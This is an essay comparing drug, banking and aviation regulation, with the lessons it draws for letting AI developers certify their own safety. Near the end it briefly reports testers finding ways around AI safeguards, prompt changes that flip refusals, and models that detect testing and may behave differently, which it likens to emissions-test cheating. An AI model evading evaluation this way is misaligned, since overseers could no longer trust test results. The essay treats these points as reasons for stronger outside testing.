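Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. It then ran a trial in about 8,000 arthritis patients to show that Vioxx caused less stomach damage than naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial showed this, but 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. The article on the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 gave the number as 17, leaving out three that happened after a cut-off date for counting heart attacks. The FDA had data on all 20 before its advisers met in February 2001.

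Merck argued that naproxen prevented heart attacks, as aspirin does. Naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks to explain the whole difference, far more than aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not settle the question.

The FDA wanted a warning on the Vioxx label but had no power to order one. It could start proceedings to withdraw the drug's approval, but that was slow and would have taken the drug from every patient, so it negotiated with Merck until April 2002. The information about heart attacks ended up in a less prominent part of the label than the agency had first proposed. The FDA also could not make Merck run a new trial on heart risk. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, when another of its trials, which compared the drug with a placebo, found that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. About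 20 million Americans had taken it.

Of the five tasks, the one that failed was checking afterwards. The sponsor had produced the evidence and the regulator had read it, but the regulator's powers after approval were too weak. The regulator's structure may also have contributed. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, told the Senate in November 2004 that the office that approved a drug also judged later reports of harm, and so had a reason to defend its decision. In 2007 Congress gave the agency power to order label changes and new studies, with fines for companies that refused. The law did not move safety decisions to a separate agency, although that would have dealt with Graham's objection more directly.

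### Aducanumab

Biogen's drug aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 the company stopped two large, identical trials because an interim analysis predicted that both would fail. In the more complete data, patients on the high dose in one trial declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on the placebo.

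Biogen attributed the conflict to differences in how many patients had received the full dose for long enough. Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, did not accept this explanation, which Biogen had developed after seeing the results. In November 2020, the agency asked its advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes.

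The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 anyway, under a procedure for serious diseases that accepts an indirect sign of benefit if it is reasonably likely to predict a real one. The sign was the removal of amyloid, which FDA officials had told the advisers they were not relying on. Three advisers resigned, including Kesselheim. A congressional investigation later found that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen and had not properly recorded many of their contacts. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

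The failure here was in deciding whether to approve the drug. The FDA's statistician had judged the evidence correctly, and Biogen had not hidden the failed trial. Senior officials also changed the standard after the results were in. Agreeing on endpoints in advance is meant to stop a sponsor from doing this, but it does not stop the agency.

Later evidence partly supports those officials. A similar drug, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial, so removing amyloid had some value as a sign that a drug would help patients. But the benefit was small, and the FDA did not have that trial in 2021.

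### Zolgensma

Zolgensma is a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that kills many affected infants. The FDA approved it in May 2019. A month later AveXis, the Novartis subsidiary that made it, told the agency that staff had manipulated data from mouse tests comparing the strength of an earlier version of the therapy with a later one. AveXis had known about the allegation since March, before the approval.

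The sponsor had given the FDA false data, and the reviewers' re-analysis did not catch the problem because it relied on those data. The agency learned the truth only when the company reported it, after approval. This resembles the failure at Boeing, whose staff knew about the bad simulator result and did not pass it on.

Zolgensma did much less damage than the MAX, however, because the case for the drug did not depend on the mouse data. In an early trial, all 15 treated children were alive and breathing without permanent support at 20 months old, compared with 8% of similar children in earlier records. The FDA said the manipulated data were a small part of the application, left the drug on the market, and closed the case in March 2020 without a penalty. Novartis promised to report any credible allegation about its data to the agency within five working days, but companies have less reason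 to report quickly if they expect no penalty.

Of these three well-known scandals, only the Zolgensma case involved a failure in the task that the FDA leaves to companies. This is mildly encouraging for the model, but the three cases are not a fair sample. People learn about bad official decisions because the files are public, while a company that manipulated its data without being caught would not appear on any list of scandals.

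### Fewer staff, faster reviews and one trial

The FDA's checks depend on experienced staff, and the agency has lost many of them. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said that reviewers and inspectors would keep theirs, but buyouts and resignations followed. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency still had more than 1,000 open positions in November 2026 and that the shortage was affecting drug companies.

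The agency was also trying to work faster. In June 2025 Marty Makary, then its commissioner, launched the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which promised some companies a decision in one to two months. A company could apply with a 350-word statement. *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program*, an Associated Press report in The Independent, described confusion about which officials could legally approve these drugs. Review scientists and their immediate supervisors had nearly always made such decisions. Senior officials told some staff reviewing an anti-obesity pill that they could skip certain regulatory steps. The White House announced vouchers for drug companies alongside price cuts by those companies.

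Kesselheim doubted that reviewers could do their usual work in that time. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*, a conference report. Staff sometimes resisted, delaying the review of two drugs in the programme, partly over safety concerns that included a patient's death.

BioSpace's *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’* reported that the FDA had issued 22 vouchers and approved seven drugs this way by June 2026. Makary had left in May under pressure. In June an internal memo confirmed that Tracy Beth Høeg, the former acting head of the FDA's drug centre, had interfered in the review of a diabetes drug. The agency put the programme on hold in November (Barrie, 2026, *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice*).

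These problems resemble the aducanumab case more than the Zolgensma case because the pressure on reviewers came from above. Drug approval protects the public from a sponsor's optimism only if the officials who decide are independent of both the sponsor and the politicians who want the drug approved.

Makary also announced that the FDA would normally require one main trial instead of two. The agency had already made exceptions, for example for rare diseases. Supporters expect the change to bring drugs to patients sooner, but it could also lead to more useless drugs being approved, depending on how strong a result the FDA requires from the single trial. At the usual threshold, a useless drug would be 40 times as likely to pass one trial as to pass two. The FDA could remove that difference by requiring a much stronger result, which a large trial can provide if the drug works well.

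A second trial can expose errors that affect the whole of the first, such as an unusual group of patients or a flaw in how the sponsor ran it. A stricter threshold would not help with these. Biogen ran two trials of aducanumab, and Massie's objections rested largely on the conflict between them. If the company had run only the successful one, the FDA's reviewers would have had much less reason to doubt it.

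## Can a regulator acquire the expertise it lacks?

The FDA can redo a drug company's calculations because it employs thousands of people who can do that work. In the early 1990s it had far fewer, and both companies and patients complained about how long drug reviews took. The FDA, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the FAA have all tried to make up for a lack of expertise, although arguments for delegation usually take that lack as given. Their records show roughly what it took.

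Hiring experts solves only part of what people call an expertise gap. It helps when a regulator's staff lack the skill to judge the evidence, but not when the evidence never reaches them or when they understand a danger but lack the legal power to make anyone act on it. The FAA's poor guidance on how fast pilots react was a failure of skill. But its engineers had no access to the simulator test in which a Boeing pilot struggled with MCAS, and extra engineers would not have seen it either. With Vioxx, the FDA lacked the legal power to order a warning.

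### Drug reviewers paid by drug companies

Before 1992 Congress paid for the FDA's drug reviews out of taxes, and companies often waited more than two years for a decision. A drug that will bring in $500 million a year loses about $42 million of sales for each month of delay, because its patent keeps running. Companies therefore had good reason to pay for more reviewers if the money bought faster decisions. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which let the agency collect fees from manufacturers (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The first round of fees paid for about 600 more staff.

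Each version of the law lasts five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a written agreement on performance goals, such as finishing reviews within a set time, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). The public can comment on the agreement, and Congress must pass the new law.

The FDA's spending from the fees grew from $292 million in the first five years to $5.4 billion in the five years to 2022, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. In fiscal 2025 fees covered 77% of the $1.76 billion cost of reviewing drug applications. That total supported the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff, or about $341,000 each, including rent, computers and contractors. Congress still has to contribute, since the FDA may not spend the fees unless it also spends at least as much tax money on reviews as it did in 1997,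 adjusted for inflation.

Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Review times had already been improving before the fees, but the economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues accounted for this in a 2005 study and still found that the fees had shortened them substantially. The *Primer* from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, also credits the fee agreements with making review times shorter and more stable.

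In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approvals under the first two versions of the law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew over safety had caused the loss of at most 56,000. These figures depend heavily on assumptions about how much good each drug did, but they suggest that the extra reviewers were worth the money.

### Do the fees buy influence?

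Critics doubt that an agency can stay independent of the companies that pay most of its reviewers. The simplest version of this objection fails because a company pays when it submits an application, whatever the FDA decides. *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins* (Eglovitch, 2025) puts the fee for an application with clinical data at $4.3 million in fiscal 2025. Application fees are meant to supply only 20% of the revenue, and annual fees on drugs already on sale supply the rest. A formula in the law sets the total the agency aims to collect, so rejecting a drug barely affects its budget.

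The industry has more influence over the terms on which the money arrives. The FDA's authority to collect fees expires in September 2027, according to *PDUFA VIII*, the agency's page on the next renewal. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, warns that in earlier rounds layoff notices were prepared for thousands of reviewers because the deadline was approaching. BIO wants Congress to renew the law, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But if the warning is accurate, FDA officials negotiate with the industry while their staff's jobs are at risk.

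The most important thing the FDA and drug companies negotiate is the timetable for reviews. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2012 study. Difficult applications may take longer and also carry more risk, which could explain some of the pattern. The findings are better evidence that deadlines lead to mistakes than that companies buy approvals, although the companies help set the deadlines.

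The fees also affected which kinds of expertise the FDA acquired. The 1992 law let the agency spend them on reviewing applications, including hiring reviewers, but not on most monitoring of drugs after approval. This limit still applied when Vioxx went on sale in 1999. Congress relaxed it in 2002 and largely removed it in 2007.

Extra funding has not always led to more reviewers, either. The current agreement provides for 352 new positions over five years. The law also lets the FDA collect extra fees when its workload grows, but by the end of fiscal 2025 its drug centre had filled only one of the four reviewer positions created this way. Its centre for vaccines and other biological products added none that year.

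Drug companies have started to question what their fees pay for. Eglovitch's *PDUFA VIII* (2026) reported that industry negotiators asked in February why payroll spending from the fees had risen by about 6% in a year when the drug centre's staffing fell by about 1%. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII* reported a Pfizer executive's view that the usual increases in funding and staff no longer deliver the same return. According to BIO's *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026), the proposed agreement nevertheless keeps the existing review timelines and adds outside assessments of what determines whether an application succeeds at the first attempt.

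### The European Central Bank rechecks banks' models

In November 2014 the ECB took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks. National supervisors had approved those banks' internal models and had often interpreted the same rules differently. At the start of 2016 the ECB began reviewing the models, as its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes. It spent the first year or so writing a common guide to the rules and a standard set of tests. Between spring 2017 and the end of 2019, its teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks.

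Each team asked for the same kinds of data, ran the same checks and interviewed the bank's staff. Experts from the ECB and other countries' supervisors then compared the draft reports, so that similar faults led to similar findings. The bank could comment, and the ECB issued a binding decision with deadlines for fixing the faults.

The teams recorded more than 5,800 faults that banks had to correct, and rated about 30% of them as serious. For lending to households and small firms, 67% of investigations found at least one serious problem with estimates of default probability. Of the investigations that examined estimates of loss given default, 95% found at least one serious problem with them. For lending to larger companies and other banks, some lenders had too few defaults to base their estimates on representative losses.

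The ECB could protect depositors before banks repaired their models. Suppose a model assumes that the bank will lose 20% of a defaulted loan, and inspectors think the data cannot support a figure below 30%. The ECB can require the bank to use 30% until it fixes the model, which raises the capital requirement for those loans by half. Of the 253 decisions that followed the investigations, 74% restricted how the bank could use its model.

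The review raised risk-weighted assets by 12% for the models it covered, or about €275 billion. At the basic requirement of 8%, the banks would need about €22 billion more capital. The ECB (2021) explained that the banks held more risk than they had estimated, which fits what economists had found in German loan records.

The figure is the ECB's own estimate of its project's effect, and it includes model changes that banks had themselves requested. The ECB also accepted that some findings reflected unclear guidance or past national practice. Its inspectors mostly checked whether models followed the rules. The accuracy of the corrected estimates will depend on how many borrowers default in later years.

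The ECB could acquire the expertise it lacked because it had access and legal power from the beginning, including the power to revoke a bank's permission to use a model. Banks pay the ECB an annual supervision fee, but the ECB does not negotiate its performance goals with them in return.

Acquiring the necessary skill was harder. The ECB hired new staff, moved others from different kinds of inspection and relied heavily on consultants. Because consulting firms also sell services to banks, their contracts required them to keep project teams separate and to avoid related work for a period afterwards. The ECB checked for conflicts of interest before assigning a firm to an investigation.

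These measures did not create a large enough permanent workforce. The ECB had too few model inspectors before the review, and the shortage was worse by 2020 because banks were submitting corrected models and each major change needed approval. The ECB planned to add inspectors, run fewer and lighter investigations, and encourage banks to use fewer models. The Basel Committee's ban on banks' own estimates of loss given default for large companies also reduces the skill a regulator needs, but it makes the rule less precise.

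### Forty-seven people overseeing Boeing

View from the Wing, a travel blog that supports delegation, argues that the FAA would have to build a second Boeing to do the company's certification work itself. It compares about 400 FAA certification engineers with 40,000 to 45,000 engineers at Boeing, but gives no source for either number. The comparison also overstates what the FAA would need, because an engineer can ask what happens when a sensor fails without being able to design the aircraft.

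The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's ODA unit had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation's account of the DOT inspector general's 2021 audit. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members at the time, or about 32 for each FAA employee. The FAA engineers also had their own certification work, and the inspector general found that they struggled to balance it with oversight. In 2015, the inspector general had found that the FAA lacked a proper method for working out how many staff it needed, Elias reports.

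Congress tried to rebuild these skills in the 2020 law that followed the MAX crashes. It authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep engineers, software experts and specialists in how pilots interact with aircraft, and another $10 million a year for training. The FAA's certification service had a budget of about $260 million for 1,350 staff, so at the same average cost $27 million would pay for about 140 more people. Drug companies pay the FDA about 50 times that $27 million in fees every year. Congress also barred the FAA from rewarding employees for meeting certification deadlines, which is almost the opposite of what it accepts in drug approval.

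Firms can lose expertise too. In November 2021 the FAA wrote to Boeing that some of the engineers the company had appointed to act for the agency did not know the technical requirements for approving an aircraft, HeraldNet reported. In many cases an engineer's own manager and mentor had sat on the panel that approved the appointment. Many of the appointees had replaced experienced engineers who took early retirement, according to Niles's *FAA To Start Vetting, Monitoring Boeing Inspectors*. From January 2022 the FAA interviewed candidates itself and had the final say. FAA staff evidently knew enough to recognise weak appointees. Without that ability, delegation would have been hard to justify, because it assumes that the firm's people know more than the regulator's.

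Progress since then has been uneven. At a hearing in April 2024, Senate Commerce Committee chair Maria Cantwell said that studying how pilots behave had not been a priority and that the government still needed to build expertise, according to the Office of Senator Cantwell. That October the inspector general found that the FAA did not use data to decide which parts of Boeing's production to audit, as AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reported. The FAA also had no criteria for returning delegated authority to the company. When officials tried to return some of that authority in 2023, their case for the 787 rested on only three inspections, according to View from the Wing. The later experiment, in which Boeing and FAA inspectors issued certificates in alternate weeks, was a much better test and did not need many more staff.

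### Staff who leave for industry

All of these regulators needed people whom companies also wanted to hire. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 FDA doctors who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. Reviewers who hope for such a job might be lenient with a future employer. They might instead be demanding, since a company will pay more for someone who knows how to satisfy a strict regulator.

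Evidence from banking favours the second explanation. In "The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation" (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used published CVs to follow the careers of American bank regulators. More of them left for the private sector when regulators were taking more enforcement action, so the jobs do not look like rewards for leniency. Agencies also lost more staff during economic booms, and better-educated staff tended to leave sooner. On this evidence, the main drawback of hiring people with valuable skills is having to replace them often.

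Under the 2020 aviation law, an FAA employee may not supervise the oversight of a manufacturer that employed them in the past year, and former inspectors and engineers may not represent a manufacturer before the FAA if they worked on its oversight. These limits are fairly narrow. A broad ban on working in the industry would prevent more conflicts of interest, but many good engineers would then refuse to work for the FAA.

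### AI testers who need permission

Governments have already acquired some skill in testing AI. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 and hired senior researchers who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In September 2025 OpenAI said that testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which together could let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. It also said that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, after OpenAI gave the British testers unreleased safeguards and versions of its models that did not refuse requests. OpenAI chose what to publish, so this is a favourable account, but it shows that government testers can find faults that a developer's own staff have missed.

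They had that access because OpenAI agreed to it. The US still relied on developers' consent in 2026. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to create a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, MeriTalk reports. Under the order, the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. A developer can therefore decline to take part, and officials cannot test models it withholds or require it to fix problems they find.

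For dangers that testers know how to look for, regulators mainly lack access and legal power, which Congress could grant more quickly than the FDA built up its reviewers. The bill to require NSA review would close much of this gap. Skill is the larger problem when nobody, including the developer, knows whether a test result means a model could cause a catastrophe. Government testers would need to work on that question for years, and the banking evidence suggests these testers will be hardest to keep while the AI industry is booming.

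## What do the precedents predict for AI, and where does the comparison fail?

Aviation, banking and drug approval support four predictions about AI developers that write and apply their own safety rules. Any of them could be wrong, so it helps to say in advance what evidence would count against them.

### Four predictions

When a firm's own measurements determine how much a rule costs it, they will drift in the firm's favour, most of all where the cost is highest. This prediction comes from banking, where German banks gave lower default estimates when those estimates set their capital requirements, and weak banks gave lower estimates than strong ones. The Basel Committee knew about the incentive and at least fixed the formula and the confidence level. Under California's SB 53, a developer chooses both the test and the capability threshold, so drift could appear in either. The incentive should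 be strongest when a model is close to a threshold that would delay its release, and at companies that are short of money or behind their rivals. The prediction would look wrong if developers often declared that their models had crossed expensive thresholds and outside testers got similar results on the same models.

Outside reviewers will miss dangers that the firm has classed as minor, especially when they come from late changes. Boeing's software for the 737 MAX is the obvious case, but normal procedure also makes such mistakes likely. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which guides manufacturers on assessing failures, calls for a very thorough analysis of a potentially catastrophic failure. For a "major" one, engineering judgment and comparison with similar systems may be enough. When a manufacturer modifies an already certified aircraft, the work may end with a simple statement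 that the old assessment still applies. Some sorting is unavoidable, because nobody can examine everything, but it makes the review depend heavily on the first classification, which the manufacturer usually proposes.

AI developers modify their products all the time. They may connect an existing model to new tools, let it work unsupervised for longer, or train it further on a narrow task, and treat each step as an update that needs no new tests. The FAA warns that failures that look minor or major individually can be catastrophic together, and the same could be true of updates. This suggests that dangerous abilities will tend to arrive through a series of small changes while reviewers are watching the big launches. Incidents involving models that had recently passed a full set of tests for the ability in question would be evidence against this prediction.

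A firm's evidence about its own product is reliable to the extent that somebody else fixed the test in advance and can reanalyze the data. The FDA's files on antidepressants were more accurate than the medical journals because only the agency had these advantages. A developer that designs its own test, runs it and publishes a summary is much like a drug company writing for a journal. Its results would deserve more trust if an outsider had set the questions, the pass mark and the number of attempts beforehand. Current practice falls far short of this. Brundage and colleagues report that when developers give outside assessors confidential information, they usually do so under private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

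The precedents predict that the state's ability to check AI firms will depend on money and legal access. The FDA gained reviewers when drug companies began paying fees, and the European Central Bank could correct banks' models because it had a right to the data and the power to restrict the models' use. Brundage and colleagues point out that government agencies often cannot match private salaries, and see this as a reason to rely on private auditors under public oversight. The FDA and ECB give more reason for hope, because both built a substantial staff of reviewers or inspectors within about five years. Five years is a long time in AI, however, and the ECB never had as many inspectors as it wanted. If Congress gave AI testers a steady income and a legal right to examine models, and they still could not judge the evidence after five years, that would count against the prediction.

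### Can anyone agree on how to measure the risk?

These predictions depend on AI being enough like the older technologies. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems while they are in use, draws on the same three industries and finds that each offers only partial lessons. The differences do not all affect the predictions in the same way, so they need separate treatment.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that what to measure in AI is more contested than a clinical endpoint, such as a heart attack, or an airworthiness standard. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find that no major framework for AI regulation, including the EU's AI Act, puts a number on acceptable risk or gives a technical method for checking it. They also cite research in which small changes to a prompt's form switched leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful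 requests at rates of 5% to 20%. A firm that can choose among several defensible methods can choose the one that gives the answer it wants, which makes drift more likely and harder to prove in AI than in banking.

Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which it applies. A statistical test would then check the system without access to its inner workings. This resembles the division of work in Basel II, except that an outsider could run the test. However, their worked example is an automatic braking system for cars, and their method measures how a system responds to random disturbances, not to deliberate attacks. A catastrophe involving frontier AI could easily begin with someone trying to get around the safeguards. Their division of work would transfer to frontier AI much better than their test.

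Agreed methods also have limits. According to Levy and Perl, nobody has attributed a commercial air crash to a failure in software certified under aviation's main software standard. The 737 MAX crashes are consistent with this, because the software followed Boeing's specification, which was itself dangerous.

### Speed of change and number of firms

The MAX project took five years, and an AI developer may release a dozen models in that time. Faster change makes reviewers more likely to miss a late modification, and it is also the usual argument for leaving the work to developers. But frequent releases also give a regulator more chances to learn whether its judgments were right. The FAA gets few such chances because new airliner designs are rare. If a tester concludes in March that a model cannot do something, and users get it to do so by June, the tester can use that lesson when testing the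 next model.

The small number of firms mostly makes public checking easier. *Certified Safe* gave this as one reason an approval gate could suit AI, along with the fairly standard steps developers follow to build their models. The FDA can inspect only about 1% of clinical trial sites, but a regulator overseeing about five frontier developers could keep staff at all of them and examine every major model. The number of developers to check may grow if dangerously capable models keep getting cheaper to build.

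Having few firms also has drawbacks. Each firm matters more to investors and politicians, so officials may hesitate to stop it. Regulators also lose a way to catch bias. Economists could show that German banks understated risk by using the ratings that several banks had given the same borrower, but AI developers normally rate only their own models. A regulator could fill this gap by requiring several outside teams to test the same model with the developer's methods, then comparing the results.

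### Penalties after the event

A firm that expects to pay damages for its mistakes has a reason to judge itself honestly. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that voluntary standards may already carry some legal weight in the United States. American courts judge negligence by what would have been reasonable, and common practice is not a complete defence. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat operator at fault for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse a weak safeguard just by showing that its rivals' safeguards were equally weak.

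A company cannot lose more than it is worth. Kierans and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where a severe accident could cost more than the industry could pay and US law has capped liability since 1957. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is about to release a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million. A $500 million safeguard that removed the risk would save the public far more than it cost, but shareholders would lose money on it. Boeing, by contrast, could pay more than $2.5 billion under its 2021 agreement and stay in business.

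Aircraft makers also lose customers if their products crash. Brundage and colleagues credit part of aviation's safety record to this overlap between the industry's interests and the public's, because people would fly much less if flying were dangerous. But someone killed by an engineered pandemic may never have used the AI model that helped cause it. Penalties and lost sales are therefore a weaker deterrent for AI developers than for aircraft makers when the harm is catastrophic, which strengthens the case for checking models before release. For smaller harms, the older industries are still a fair guide.

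Severe penalties can also discourage firms from reporting problems. *Beyond Training* discusses a proposal to improve incident reporting under the EU's AI Act by copying aviation, which separates reports of mistakes from questions of liability and has independent authorities investigate. It considers aviation most useful as a model for this part of AI governance.

### What a clean record can prove

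Errors in the older industries show up in outcomes at very different rates. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 1,000, each patient has a 99.9% chance of escaping it, and the chance that 3,000 patients all escape it is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. So if a trial of 3,000 patients finds no cases, we can be fairly confident that the true rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000.

The general rule follows from the same reasoning. If the chance of harm in each trial is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. We want the largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

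(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug researchers call this the rule of three. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to study 1,250 patients who received an inhaled painkiller. If none had developed liver problems, the researchers could have been 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

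The rule of three assumes that researchers would have noticed the harm, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* pairs it with questions about how thoroughly they looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. When a side effect first appears after a drug has gone on sale, under regulatory guidance, companies should estimate its frequency with the rule and not from the rate of voluntary reports, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Incident reports from AI developers will have the same weakness as voluntary reports, since a low count may only mean that few people were looking.

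The table applies the rule to the standards in each industry.

| Harm | Rate to rule out | Clean record needed | What regulators rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect of a drug | 1 in 1,000 patients | 3,000 patients | Trials, then reports after approval |
| Loss that exhausts a bank's capital | Once in 1,000 years | 3,000 years of one bank's experience | A formula fed with default rates |
| Catastrophic failure of an aircraft system | Once in a billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours | Analysis of how parts could fail |
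| Catastrophe caused by an AI model | No agreed figure | Unknown | Under SB 53, the developer's own assessment |

Only the drug standard can feasibly be tested directly. The 45 German banks in the economists' study provide 225 bank-years of data over five years. Even if none of them had run out of capital, that record could only rule out an annual failure rate above about 1 in 75. In practice the evidence would be weaker, because a recession hits all the banks at once and their records are not independent.

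Supervisors can check the default rates that banks put into the formula, but the step from an ordinary year to a once-in-1,000-years disaster rests on theory. The Basel Committee chose a model in which a single factor, roughly the state of the economy, drives the losses that banks cannot diversify away. It did so partly because the capital needed for a loan would then depend only on that loan, which kept the calculation manageable for banks and supervisors. The committee said the choice did not mean it preferred this model to others.

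A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to build up the clean record in the table. Testing software in advance is no easier. In the NASA study *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that the first failure would take, on average, more than a million years to appear with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

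There is no base rate for an AI catastrophe. If developers had released 100 frontier models without one, the rule of three would put the risk at no more than about 3% per release, with 95% confidence. A 3% risk would not be reassuring, and even that estimate would be too optimistic, because the rule assumes that every release carries the same risk, while each new model can do things that its predecessors could not.

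### Who does the analysis?

Since nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours, engineers reach the figure by analysis. The number itself began as a rough calculation. The FAA traces it to British regulators who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one in a million flight hours and estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave one in 10 million. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and shared the total equally among them:

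1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

To show that a design meets this standard, a manufacturer breaks a possible disaster into smaller, measurable events. In one FAA example, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a part has already failed unnoticed, and the remaining part fails once in a million hours. Multiplying the two gives a one in a billion chance of disaster per hour, provided that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli found that this assumption is hard to justify for software. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same program so that each version is a backup if another fails, but nobody can show by experiment that the versions will fail independently at such low rates.

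AI safeguards raise the same difficulty. Suppose a model refuses most requests for help with weapons, a filter blocks suspicious answers, and a monitoring system cuts off users who keep trying. If each safeguard stops 99% of attempts and they fail independently, one attempt in a million succeeds. If the same disguised requests get past all three, one in 100 succeeds. The developer could report 99% for each safeguard in either case.

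When outcomes cannot show whether a risk analysis is wrong, whoever chooses its assumptions largely decides how much risk the public bears. Boeing's low rating of the danger from its MAX software, for example, depended on assumptions about flight conditions and pilots' reaction times. Letting a firm analyse the risk of a rare catastrophe is therefore a much bigger concession than letting it count side effects, although both are ways of producing evidence. A public body need not write the whole analysis, but it should set or approve the main assumptions, as the FAA must now do for pilots' behaviour, and have someone outside the firm redo the steps the answer depends on.

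Aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe can be applied without estimating probabilities. An AI rule could similarly forbid a release if the failure of one safeguard would allow a catastrophe. An official would need less expertise to apply this rule than to do a full risk analysis, although somebody would still have to judge whether two safeguards were separate.

### Is AI easier to check than an aircraft?

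AI models are in some ways easier to check than drugs. A model is a computer file, so a tester can work on an exact copy of the product, run thousands of copies at once and start again from the same point after each attempt. The FDA can redo a drug company's calculations, but it cannot give the same patients the drug again to see whether the doctors recorded the results honestly. An outsider could repeat the whole experiment on an AI model, which would expose the kind of false data that AveXis gave the FDA about its gene therapy.

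Testing can also go much faster than use. The million-year estimate was for flight software that handles ten inputs every second. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a month, and each took a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing would meet the same standard. AI systems that answer separate requests fall between these extremes. By the rule of three, 3 million test requests without a dangerous answer would limit the failure rate to about 1 in a million for requests of that kind, and a large computer system could run such a test quickly.

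Even with this result, a service that received 10 million similar requests a year could give ten dangerous answers. Somebody also has to decide whether each of the 3 million test answers is dangerous, and Butler and Finelli warned that judging an output often takes longer than producing it. Most importantly, the rule assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones. Ordinary users' requests may, but attackers search for the rare request that gets a dangerous answer and then share it.

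A more promising approach is to test whether a model has a dangerous ability at all. Certification can only show that an airliner is very unlikely to crash, but a model that lacks the ability to guide someone through making a virus will not do so even if its safeguards fail. Testers may overlook an ability if they can use only the public version. The access that Brundage and colleagues list includes versions with few safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do, and permission to train the model further. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, which could make laboratory results as misleading as Volkswagen's emissions tests.

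The case for self-certification is weaker for AI than for aircraft because outsiders can test AI models more easily. Manufacturers run flight tests largely because they have the aircraft, pilots and instruments, which would be very expensive for a regulator to duplicate. Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, so an outside tester mainly needs access, computing power and skill. The main objection is security, since a copy held outside the company gives thieves another target. Testers could work on the developer's own computers instead, but they would then have to trust the developer to give them the same model it uses and sells.

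## What have AI developers done with the rules they wrote?

An outsider could check an AI model more cheaply than an aircraft, but developers do most of the checking. They also wrote most of the rules they check against, in the safety frameworks that SB 53 now requires. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their frameworks since 2023, and the changes show what firms do when they write their own standards.

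### Three safety frameworks

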